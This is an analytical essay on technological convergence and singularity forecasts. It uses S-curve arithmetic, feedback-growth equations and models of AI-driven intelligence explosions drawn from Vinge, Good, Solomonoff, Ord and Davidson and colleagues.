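In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They expected the four fields to merge because living cells, computer chips and new materials are all made of the same atoms and molecules, so tools that work at the nanometre scale should be useful in every field. One contributor imagined cognitive scientists thinking of something, nanotechnologists building it, biologists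 putting it to use and computer specialists monitoring and controlling it. The hoped-for results included direct connections between brains and machines within about twenty years. As the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, Roco had a professional interest in the field's importance.

The idea later became popular in business. In *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*, Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler (2020) describe what happens when "independent lines of accelerating technology" meet. Their list includes AI, robotics, virtual reality, digital biology, sensors, 3D printing, blockchain and very fast networks. Diamandis is an entrepreneur with a stake in several of these fields. He has started more than 20 companies, in areas that include longevity, space and venture capital, according to *The Meta-Trends for the Decade Ahead* (Moody's, 2024).

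The boldest dated forecast is in *Rethinking Humanity* (2020), by James Arbib and Tony Seba, who founded the think tank RethinkX. They predicted that technologies would converge during the 2020s to make information, energy, transport, food and materials at least ten times cheaper. They compared this to the invention of farming and called it the fastest transformation of civilisation in history. Such a change would count as singularity-like, but nearly seven years into the decade, food and transport are nowhere near ten times cheaper. Arbib chairs a family investment office that focuses on technological disruption, and Seba invests his own money in young companies. These interests give both men reasons to find disruption exciting, though they don't make the forecast wrong.

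### Three claims in one word

"Convergence" can mean that several technologies are alternative routes to the same result, that they are complementary parts of one product, or that they help one another advance. Vinge lists alternative routes. Any one of them would be enough, so the event happens as soon as the first one succeeds.

A product that depends on complementary technologies, by contrast, has to wait until the slowest one is ready. Arbib and Seba use this to explain why Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 rather than 2005 or 2009. A $600 smartphone needed mobile networks that could carry data, sensors, fast processors, compact lithium-ion batteries and a good touch screen, and each had to be good enough and cheap enough. The touch screen was the last to meet both conditions. By 2016, smartphones had gone from 3% to 81% of American mobile phones.

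This is probably the best reason to think gradual curves can add up to an abrupt change. Batteries and touch screens had been improving for decades, and neither had to speed up in 2007 for the product to arrive. But the change was abrupt only for phones and the businesses they affected. The threshold was also less sharp than it sounds, since the 3% shows that people were already using earlier smartphones.

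Arbib and Seba's other main example, the car, took longer. Engineers had the Otto engine, the forerunner of the petrol engine, by 1876 and the air-filled tyre by 1887, and the price of steel rails fell from $170 a ton in 1867 to $15 in 1898. Having the parts made the car possible, and Germany had petrol cars by 1887, but it took another 21 years for someone to make a cheap one, the Ford Model T. It cost about as much as a carriage with two cheap horses and had ten times the power.

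Mutual help means that progress in one technology makes another cheaper or better. In S-curve terms, the curves are coupled. Arbib and Seba point out that smartphone sales helped lower the price of lithium-ion batteries, which then made electric cars competitive. Vinge expected advances in AI and intelligence amplification to help each other. Only mutual help can make the curves steeper. However, help in one direction doesn't create a feedback loop, and electric cars have done very little to improve touch screens in return.

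The difference between alternative routes and complementary parts is easiest to see in dates. If t₁ to tₙ are the dates on which n technologies are ready, then

date for alternative routes = min(t₁, …, tₙ)

date for complementary parts = max(t₁, …, tₙ)

If four technologies are each equally likely to be ready at any time between 2030 and 2050, and their dates are independent, then on average the first is ready in 2034 and the last in 2046. With eight technologies, the number on Diamandis and Kotler's list, the averages are about 2032 and 2048. A longer list therefore makes the event's expected date earlier if any one technology is enough, and later if all of them are necessary. People who cite a long list as a reason to expect change soon are assuming that any one technology is enough, even if the future they describe needs them all.

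Arbib and Seba's record as forecasters fits this. In 2010 Seba predicted that by 2020 solar electricity would cost 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and batteries $200 or less per kilowatt-hour of capacity. The actual figures were under 4 cents and about $150, and mainstream forecasters had been much too cautious. Each of these forecasts extended the cost curve of a single technology. In 2017 the think tank predicted that by 2030 fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of passenger miles on American roads. That forecast depended on combining cheap batteries, ride-hailing apps and reliable self-driving software. The batteries and apps arrived roughly on time, but the software was late, and with four years left robotaxis provide a tiny share of those miles.

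The think tank also predicted that world oil demand would peak by 2020, and its founders counted that year's slump as a success. The slump was mostly due to the pandemic, and demand has since risen past its earlier peak. Their forecast that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would peak by 2020 has held up better. A handful of forecasts can't prove much, especially as Arbib and Seba chose which of their early ones to list. But a forecast is less likely to come true when it needs several things to go right. If three parts each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and the chances are independent, there is only a 51% chance that all three will be.

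### What four routes are worth

Suppose that each of Vinge's four routes has a 20% chance of succeeding by some date. (The figure is only for illustration.) If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

chance of all four = 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

Together, the four routes make a singularity much more likely if any one is enough, but the chance is close to zero if all four are necessary. If the routes are perfectly correlated, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 20% in either case.

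Real technologies are probably only partly independent. One way to model this is to assume that every route depends on the same condition, such as much cheaper computing, but that the routes are otherwise independent. Each route still has a 20% chance overall.

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it does | At least one succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
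| 100% | 20% | 59% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The chance that at least one route succeeds can't be higher than the chance that the shared condition holds. So a forecaster who learns that four routes depend on the same thing should become less confident that at least one will succeed, and more confident that if one does, they all will.

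In the popular version of the argument, Diamandis and Kotler describe the converging technologies as "formerly independent waves". If the technologies were still independent, one could stall without affecting the rest, but they couldn't speed one another up. If they now depend on one another, they may all advance faster, but a failure in one can also slow the others. This mutual help could still raise the overall probability, because it might lift each route's own chance well above 20%. But a forecaster who counts this help can't also treat the technologies as fully separate chances of success, because it makes them less independent.

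Several technologies are unlikely to arrive together unless their progress is highly correlated. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) mentions superintelligent organisms, tiny robots that repair the body from inside and direct communication between minds among the ideas that proponents of the singularity ask people to take seriously. Nordmann thinks the boldness of the story helps people set aside their doubts. Each added technology makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true in full.

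### What the routes share

By Vinge's own account, all four of his routes depend on better computer hardware. AI, networks and interfaces depend largely on it, and he later added that biology depends on it too, "in an indirect way", presumably because biologists need computers to read genomes and model cells. He also based his dates largely on the trend in hardware. Having four routes is therefore a reason to think that one of them will work eventually, but little reason to expect that by 2030, since a long delay in hardware would delay them all.

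The four technologies share other inputs besides hardware. The same investors and governments pay for much of the work on all four, so a financial crisis could hold them all back at once. AI companies, network companies and makers of brain implants compete for many of the same engineers, and biology increasingly needs people who can write software. AI and networks run in the same data centres and use the same electricity supplies. Interfaces and biology need far less power, but they also need computing.

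Competition for these inputs can have the opposite effect from a shared dependence. If investors put nearly all their money into whichever route looks best, its success comes partly at the expense of the others. In the extreme case, only one of the four can ever succeed. If each still has a 20% chance, the chance that one succeeds is 80%, higher than for independent routes, and the chance that all four do is zero. The effect of a shared input therefore depends on whether more for one technology means less for another, as with a fixed budget, or whether they all gain together, as when chips get cheaper.

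Technologies with different inventors aren't necessarily independent either. In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010) uses "convergence" in a different sense, to mean the tendency of inventors working separately to arrive at the same invention at about the same time. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several catalogues of such coincidences, covering 1,546 cases, and found roughly the pattern one would expect if the inventors were interchangeable. The most likely explanation is that the same knowledge and tools had become available to all of them. Seemingly unrelated technologies could arrive together for the same reason.

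Having four routes does protect a forecast against some kinds of failure. When Vinge wrote the essay, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were well known for arguing that a computer could not have a mind just by running a program. Vinge accepted that if they were right, "we might never see a Singularity". That seems too pessimistic, because two of his routes, improving the human brain and giving a person a very good computer interface, would still rely on a human mind. Those routes could work even if Penrose and Searle were right.

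Underestimating the brain's computing power would also delay progress through interfaces and biology much less than it would delay AI, because both start with a working brain. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that a single nerve cell does far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap would take about 20 years to close and the larger one about 66.

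Dependence on software is a weakness that more of Vinge's routes share. In 2003 Vinge said the strongest argument against a singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law in which the most that a software system can do grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. AI, networks and interfaces all need complex software, so under this law all three would slow down together, and only biology would have much chance of avoiding the slowdown.

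## The view that only feedback can produce a singularity

On a fourth view, the number of curves matters much less than whether progress makes further progress faster. Having several routes to superhuman intelligence makes it more likely that one will succeed, but it doesn't speed up any of them.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design another that was better again. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

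The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put numbers on the idea twenty years later, and Ord retells his model in a simplified form. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI programs running on those computers then take over the engineers' work. After the first doubling the programs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

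2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is slower. It starts with computing costs that halve every four years. A fixed yearly budget buys artificial researchers, who join the human ones, and computing costs fall faster as the combined community grows. The model reaches infinity in under five years with the largest budget he considered, in about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and in about 21 years with a hundredth.

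Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He still thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He also saw that computing costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving. He wrote that beyond the technologies already in sight, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His feedback loop therefore depended on the same chain of S-curves as Kurzweil's argument.

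### Why an asymptote needs feedback

If progress depends only on outside circumstances, such as a research budget that doesn't respond to progress, then total progress is finite on every date as long as the budget is, however many technologies share the money. The same is true if the budget sets the growth rate, as in the version of Kurzweil's equation with rising spending. A vertical asymptote requires the growth rate to rise because the quantity itself has risen.

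Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) shows how feedback changes the growth law. While people design AI, its growth rate depends on constant human intelligence, so AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches its designers and replaces them, its growth rate depends on its own level, and growth becomes hyperbolic. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, it takes ten years to reach the human level and a little over two more to become infinite. These numbers are illustrative, and growth during the first ten years would look the same whatever followed.

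The argument holds for an asymptote but is too strong for a singularity-like event. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, people would get a decade of progress every year with no change in the shape of the curve. The smartphone's rise was also abrupt, and it did not depend mainly on feedback.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Feedback on its own is commonplace. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, better computer chips already power better tools for designing chips. What matters is the strength of the feedback, which economists usually represent with a power r:

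dA/dt = kA^r

When r is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling is shorter than the one before by a fixed proportion. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, just as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. In the table, the first doubling always takes two years.

| r | Each later doubling takes | Ten doublings take | All doublings take |
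|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 150 years | for ever |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 28 years | for ever |
| 1 | the same time | 20 years | for ever |
| 1.1 | 7% less time | 15 years | 30 years |
| 2 | half the time | just under 4 years | 4 years |

Any r above 1 produces a singularity, but the first ten doublings take less than twice as long at r = 0.9 as at r = 1.1.

To see what determines r, many researchers start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

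dA/dt = δL^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The power λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, A has a power below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A is the efficiency of the AI software and C is the available computing power, the amount of research labour is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

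dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

So r is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the artificial workforce, and growth speeds up only if the extra workers more than make up for the harder problems. Even if a machine could design a better machine, the improvements could still peter out, which is why Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

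The model also assumes that λ stays the same at any scale, so going from one billion researchers to two billion would speed up progress by the same proportion as going from a hundred to two hundred. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* reasonably objects that this is implausible, since research divides into only so many useful tasks that people or machines can do at once. Its author still thinks automated research would probably produce an explosion.

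Feedback has been strong enough to accelerate growth before, without AI. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of human population. More people meant more farmers and more people to invent better ways of farming. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years to double again, then 140, 60 and 40. The loop then weakened as birth rates fell, even though food production and knowledge kept growing. A feedback loop can evidently stay strong enough to accelerate growth for a very long time and still stop doing so when one part of it fails.

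### The blow-up condition

A power of A is a convenient choice, but nothing guarantees that real feedback follows one. Ord therefore replaces it with any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

If A is rising by f(A) units a year, one more unit takes about 1/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity, t*:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, the growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When f(A) is kA², for example, the total is 1/(kA₀), which is finite. The function must also stay positive all the way up, or growth would stall.

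When f(A) is A log A, the equation that Ord shares with Kurzweil, the total is infinite. Counting doublings shows why. Each doubling of A adds the same amount to log A, so the growth rate rises in equal steps, and the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. If the first takes two years, the series is approximately

2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + ⅖ + …

This series starts with the same two terms as the Solomonoff series, but its terms shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Under a power law, all superexponential growth leads to a singularity, so anyone who uses only power laws will miss the possibility of superexponential growth without one.

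It is less clear how much the distinction matters in practice. The hundredth doubling in this series comes after a little over ten years, when A is about 10^30 times its starting level. Most real quantities would reach a limit long before that, whichever equation described their growth. Ord hopes that categories based on behaviour at infinity are still useful in a finite world, but accepts that they may not be.

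The blow-up condition also depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so no stretch of data can settle whether growth is singular. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date even though the growth looks explosive.

### The time each generation takes

In these equations, every improvement instantly speeds up the next one. But a company has to train a new AI system before that system can help build its successor. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. For AI, each step may last months or years.

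Let A₀ be the starting level and Aₙ the level after n rounds of improvement. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose that each round takes a year, A starts at 1 and f(A) is A². The continuous equation would reach infinity after one year. If A grows in yearly steps instead, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after ten years it has 209 digits. It is still finite, because only ten rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount. A fixed generation time therefore rules out singular growth, however strong the feedback, and so does one that keeps falling but never goes below some minimum.

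Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirements. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. For example, a process that multiplies A by 2^A in every round has no singularity if round n takes 1/n years, but a process that adds only 1/n in round n does have one if that round takes 1/n^1.01 years. The Solomonoff series qualifies because each round takes half as long as the one before.

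A shrinking doubling time isn't enough to produce a singularity. If every round takes a year but brings a much bigger jump than the last, the average doubling time falls towards zero, yet growth never becomes singular. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round takes.

It is unclear how far generation times can fall. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) acknowledge that training each new system could take months, but they expect better algorithms to shorten training, so progress might continue to accelerate. Ord accepts that generation times could fall by a large factor, but thinks they will almost certainly reach a minimum. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can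 rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but this leaves the underlying model unchanged, so repeated rewrites would soon stop producing improvements.

### An explosion that ends as an S-curve

If each round improves AI by the same proportion and generation times have a minimum, Ord expects growth to go through these phases:

1. AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research.
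2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so growth is superexponential.
3. The rounds can get no shorter, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the path becomes recognisable as an S-curve.

Suppose that each generation doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 10% less time than the last. With no minimum generation time, A would become infinite after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, the superexponential phase ends after about 9.2 years, with A at 17 million times its starting level. A then doubles every month. If the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, A gets close to it about 16 months later. With year-long generations throughout, getting that close would take 40 years.

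In this example, the singular model is accurate for more than nine years and wrong only about the ending. The result is bounded, but by most standards it would be a singularity-like event. The example doesn't show whether such an event will happen, and Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

Growth might stop at any of several ceilings. Ord lists these:

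- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The same may be true of the best possible neural network.
- **Training data.** Much useful knowledge isn't written down anywhere.
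- **The starting system.** The first self-improving AI may have flaws that stop it early.

The hardware and algorithm ceilings apply to particular technologies, so a new kind of chip or program could raise them. The feedback view therefore depends on new S-curves replacing old ones once growth nears these ceilings. Without a successor technology, an intelligence explosion might stop well short of the godlike intelligence that people often assume it would produce.

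### Infinities that do no harm

Some popular measures of AI could reach infinity harmlessly, as the average time between failures could. Ord's example is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system that became perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in the test could finish such tasks at any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. It might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and another system could be far more capable at harder problems or do the same work with much less computing power.

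Efficiency has a similar weakness, because a singularity in efficiency would not necessarily produce one in intelligence. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. In fields without such checks, even unlimited computing power might not produce good work.

Claims of a singularity depend less on the choice of scale than claims of acceleration do. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does log A, but superexponential growth in A can disappear when someone takes the logarithm.

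### Three loops with different delays

AI could improve itself by several routes at once, each with its own S-curve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the table, room for growth is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. The chances are rough estimates for a loop that AI has fully automated, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

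| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Room for growth | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a model | 12 or 13 | 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to make enough new chips | 6 | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build a factory | 5, plus 9 with solar power from space | 80% |

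The software loop is the fastest but the least likely to accelerate, because good ideas for improving software may run out. The loop in which robots build robots is the slowest but the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also improve their own design, doubling their number more than doubles their output.

The delays could shrink as well. Davidson and his co-authors note that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their brains, within days. They think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so eventually. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so the comparison shows only that something can copy complex machinery that quickly. On Ord's analysis, even a one-day minimum would give very fast exponential growth but no asymptote.

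The loops also depend on one another. Software needs chips, and better or more plentiful chips make previously impractical algorithms practical. Chip technology needs AI systems capable of research, and factories to make what they design. Chip production needs good robots as well as good designs. A later loop can therefore raise the limit of an earlier one, even after progress in the earlier one has levelled off.

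### When loops add up and when they don't

Several loops could together produce acceleration that none could produce alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill measure a loop's strength, r, by how many times its output doubles when total research effort doubles. For Jones's equation, this is λ/β. Their r is different from the power in dA/dt = kA^r, although both equal 1 at the threshold. They add the strengths of loops that work together. If two loops had strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, the growth rate would fall over time with either one alone, but their combined strength of 1.3 would be enough for acceleration.

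Under the rule that Cunningham and colleagues set out, the strength of a feedback path is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.5%, the strength of this path is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If any link has zero strength, the whole path contributes nothing. Progress accelerates if the strengths of all the paths, including any direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, add up to more than 1.

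Adding feedback loops helps less if they share a weakness. If the software and chip-technology loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one was strong enough on its own to produce acceleration. Davidson and his co-authors put the chance of acceleration from the two together at only 75%, even though the loops' strengths add. They point out that every loop would be weaker if more intelligence turned out to help research little.

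Some improvements can't substitute for one another at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the efficiency of AI researchers from the share of research tasks they can do. Greater efficiency provides more artificial workers, but their progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, but spreads a fixed number of chips across more of them. In this model, the slower of the two improvements sets the pace, so an explosion needs both to be fast enough.

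Uneven progress could also produce a spurt that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only the first. If each uses half the computing power, making the first infinitely efficient only halves the computing power the system needs. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the second algorithm too.

Money can connect loops that have no technical link, because higher output pays for more research and more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with links between fields of research. In one of its simulations, AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, and a singularity arrives within six years. A minimum generation time would make the rise finite, though possibly still very large.

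The timing of the loops determines whether the combined path looks like one explosion or several S-curves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a rapid scenario in which software improvements raise effective compute at least a millionfold within months. That shortens the delays in chip technology and production so much that the later loops take over before growth visibly slows. In the paper's bumpy scenario, the software loop runs out sooner, and growth stays slow until industry has expanded enough for the chip loops to speed it up again.

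## What adding, multiplying and chaining S-curves can produce

The four views differ partly on arithmetic, which calculation can settle. If the curves are independent, their joint result depends on how they combine. The outputs of solar panels and nuclear reactors add, because both feed the same grid. The number of chips in a data centre and the speed of each chip multiply. Jet engines replaced propellers in fast aircraft, so those two technologies form a chain. A smartphone is a fourth case, because it needs all its parts to work.

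### Adding

For this purpose it helps to write the logistic curve in terms of its midpoint:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w))

Here m is the date of the midpoint, and w, the width, is 1/k in the earlier notation. The curve takes 4.4w to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K. Its largest yearly gain, at the midpoint, is K/(4w). In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) add several such curves together to model how many well-known AI systems people have built since the 1950s.

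Take five curves, each with a ceiling of 100 and a width parameter of two years.

| | Midpoints ten years apart | Midpoints together |
|---|---|---|
| Final total | 500 | 500 |
| Largest yearly gain | 13 | 62.5 |
| Time to go from 50 to 450 | 40 years | 9 years |

If five identical logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 100, share the same midpoint, their total is a logistic curve five times as tall. If their midpoints are ten years apart, the yearly gain varies between 7 and 13, so the total rises in a roughly straight, slightly wavy line until the last curve flattens. Neither total can exceed 500, the sum of the ceilings, so neither has a vertical asymptote.

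A combination of any fixed number of logistic curves also levels off. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future, but their formula levels off whatever data go into it, so it ruled out a singularity before they fitted anything.

Independent curves are also unlikely to reach their midpoints at about the same time. If five midpoints fall at random over fifty years, the chance that all of them land within five years of one another is about 1 in 2,200. More curves make the total smoother. If 500 small curves replaced the five large ones, about 88 would be in the steep part of their climb at a typical moment, and that number would rarely fall outside 70 to 105.

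The economy may grow in roughly this additive way. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a steady amount each year, rather than by a steady percentage as economists usually assume. The yearly amount increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reached the same conclusion across countries and periods, and found that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. Equal S-curves arriving at a steady pace would produce this pattern, but so could many other processes.

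Output per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady percentage since 1830. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows how this can happen even if nothing in the economy grows exponentially. Statisticians compare the quantities sold in neighbouring years at the same prices, then chain the yearly growth rates together, instead of adding up all products on one fixed scale. Suppose that young products always take a fifth of all spending and their output rises by 10% a year, while the output of older products has stopped growing. Measured output then rises by 2% a year for as long as new products keep arriving and spending keeps moving to them, even if the number of new products each year stays constant.

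### How a sum can speed up

A sum can also accelerate without any outside influence. The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their sizes. If a small part grows much faster than the rest, its share of the total rises, which raises the average.

Suppose one part makes up 99% of the total and grows at 5% a year, while the other 1% grows at 40%. (These and the growth rates below are continuous rates, like k. At a continuous rate of 40%, a quantity grows by 49% over a year.) The total grows at 5.4% at first, 13.8% after ten years and 37% after twenty. It never grows faster than 40%, because its growth rate is a weighted average of the two parts' rates.

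For parts with constant growth rates, the total's growth rate g obeys a neat rule:

dg/dt = variance of the parts' growth rates, weighted by size

In this example, g rises by about 0.1 percentage points a year at the start and by 3 points a year around year 13, when the two parts are equal. Once the fast part dominates, hardly any variance is left and the acceleration ends. Based on mathematical analysis, *Dynamics of Heterogeneous Populations and Communities and Evolution of Distributions* describes this pattern, a "hyper-exponential" phase followed by an ordinary exponential one, as typical of mixed populations.

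*Simultaneous growth of two cancer cell lines evidences variability in growth rates* (2014) gives an example from biology, a model of tumour cells in which families of cells divide at different speeds and the growth rate of the whole culture rises linearly over time. The rise can only be approximately linear, because the culture can't grow faster than its fastest family for long.

If the fast part is an S-curve, the total's growth rate rises at first and then falls. For example, if the total starts at 100 and the 40% part has a ceiling of 1,000, that rate peaks at about 19% in year 14 or 15 and is below 2% by year 30.

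A sum of curves may explain the long acceleration of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted world output over two million years with four exponentials, which double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. So, as with world population, a formula that does not reach infinity at a finite date can fit the record.

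But a good fit doesn't show that the parts were independent. As Hanson points out, a simple sum implies that the old and new economies existed side by side without affecting each other, but farmers and hunters competed for the same land.

Fits of this sort are also too easy to obtain. A theorem in *Enhancing Monotonic Modeling with Spatio-Temporal Adaptive Awareness in Diverse Marketing* (2024) implies that sums of S-curves can approximate any continuous rising curve as closely as one likes over a limited range. In outline, the proof approximates the curve with a staircase of very small steps, then replaces each step with a steep S-curve. A sum built this way could follow the hyperbola in the opening section's table up to year 9.9, when the hyperbola stands at 100, and then go flat.

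Even a sum of three logistic curves is very flexible. *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (2024) adds three, one of them negative, to approximate a different kind of S-curve, which grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling. The paper suggests that the negative curve could represent competitors holding a new product back. That may be true for some products, but the fit would include a negative curve whether or not there were competitors.

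### Multiplying

When quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add. If the number of chips grows at a continuously compounded rate of 30% a year and the speed of each chip at 20%, total computing power grows at 50%. A sum can grow no faster than its fastest-growing part.

If five quantities each start at 1 and rise tenfold, their sum also rises tenfold, from 5 to 50, but their product rises from 1 to 100,000.

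Timing matters as much as it did for sums. In this example, each of the five rises has a width parameter of two years. If the midpoints are ten years apart, the product's growth rate varies between about 18% and 28%, and the product doubles roughly every three years for about half a century. This is close to exponential growth, although every part is an S-curve. If all five rise at the same time, the growth rate peaks at 130%, and the product increases about 13,000-fold in the middle ten years. The final level is the same either way, and it can't exceed the product of the five ceilings.

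The growth rate can also climb for a while if new parts start before old ones finish. If five parts each grow at 10% for fifty years and start ten years apart, their product grows at 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 50%. Its growth rate then falls back through the same steps as the parts stop.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about products of this kind. They take n logistic curves with ceilings of 1, and measure time x in units of the width parameter. The midpoints are α units apart, and α must be at least 2. The product is

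f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

where σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x) is the standard logistic curve. The theorem describes f in three stages:

- **Up to x = 0**, f is between a fifth of e^(nx − αn(n+1)/2) and the whole of it. This is exponential growth at n times the rate of a single part.
- **Between x = jα and x = (j + 1)α**, for each j from 0 to n − 1, f is at least e^(−α(n−j+1)(n−j)/2)/20 and at most e^(−α(n−j)(n−j−1)/2). Roughly, f ≈ e^(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²).
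- **From x = nα**, the last midpoint, f is between a quarter and 1, so almost all the growth is over.

Each part contributes its full growth rate to the product well before its midpoint, half of it at the midpoint and almost none long afterwards. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the number of parts that have not yet reached their midpoints. With five parts, a width parameter of two years and midpoints ten years apart, the growth rate starts at 250% a year and falls by 50 percentage points as each part matures. On a logarithmic chart, the product's curve bends downwards throughout. Ge and colleagues still call this exponential progress, though they note that it weakens as each part levels off.

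The five tenfold rises kept up a steady pace, unlike the curves in the theorem, because each tenfold part starts at 1 and leaves the product unchanged until its own rise begins. In the theorem, every part starts near zero and grows exponentially long before its midpoint. The theorem therefore suits a set of essential parts that have all been improving from the beginning, while the tenfold example suits optional additions to something that already works. For AI, the formula that Ge and colleagues fit to data is partly of the optional kind. It multiplies the ability of a basic language model by 1 plus a term for reasoning, a later training method, so a model with no reasoning keeps its basic ability.

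In both cases growth stops soon after the last part matures, unless new parts keep arriving. Ge and colleagues likewise conclude that exponential progress in AI would end without further breakthroughs.

They also list multiplication as an assumption that needs testing. Gains often don't multiply when improvements overlap. If two methods each make a program ten times faster by skipping the same unnecessary steps, using both makes it ten times faster, not a hundred.

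### Chaining

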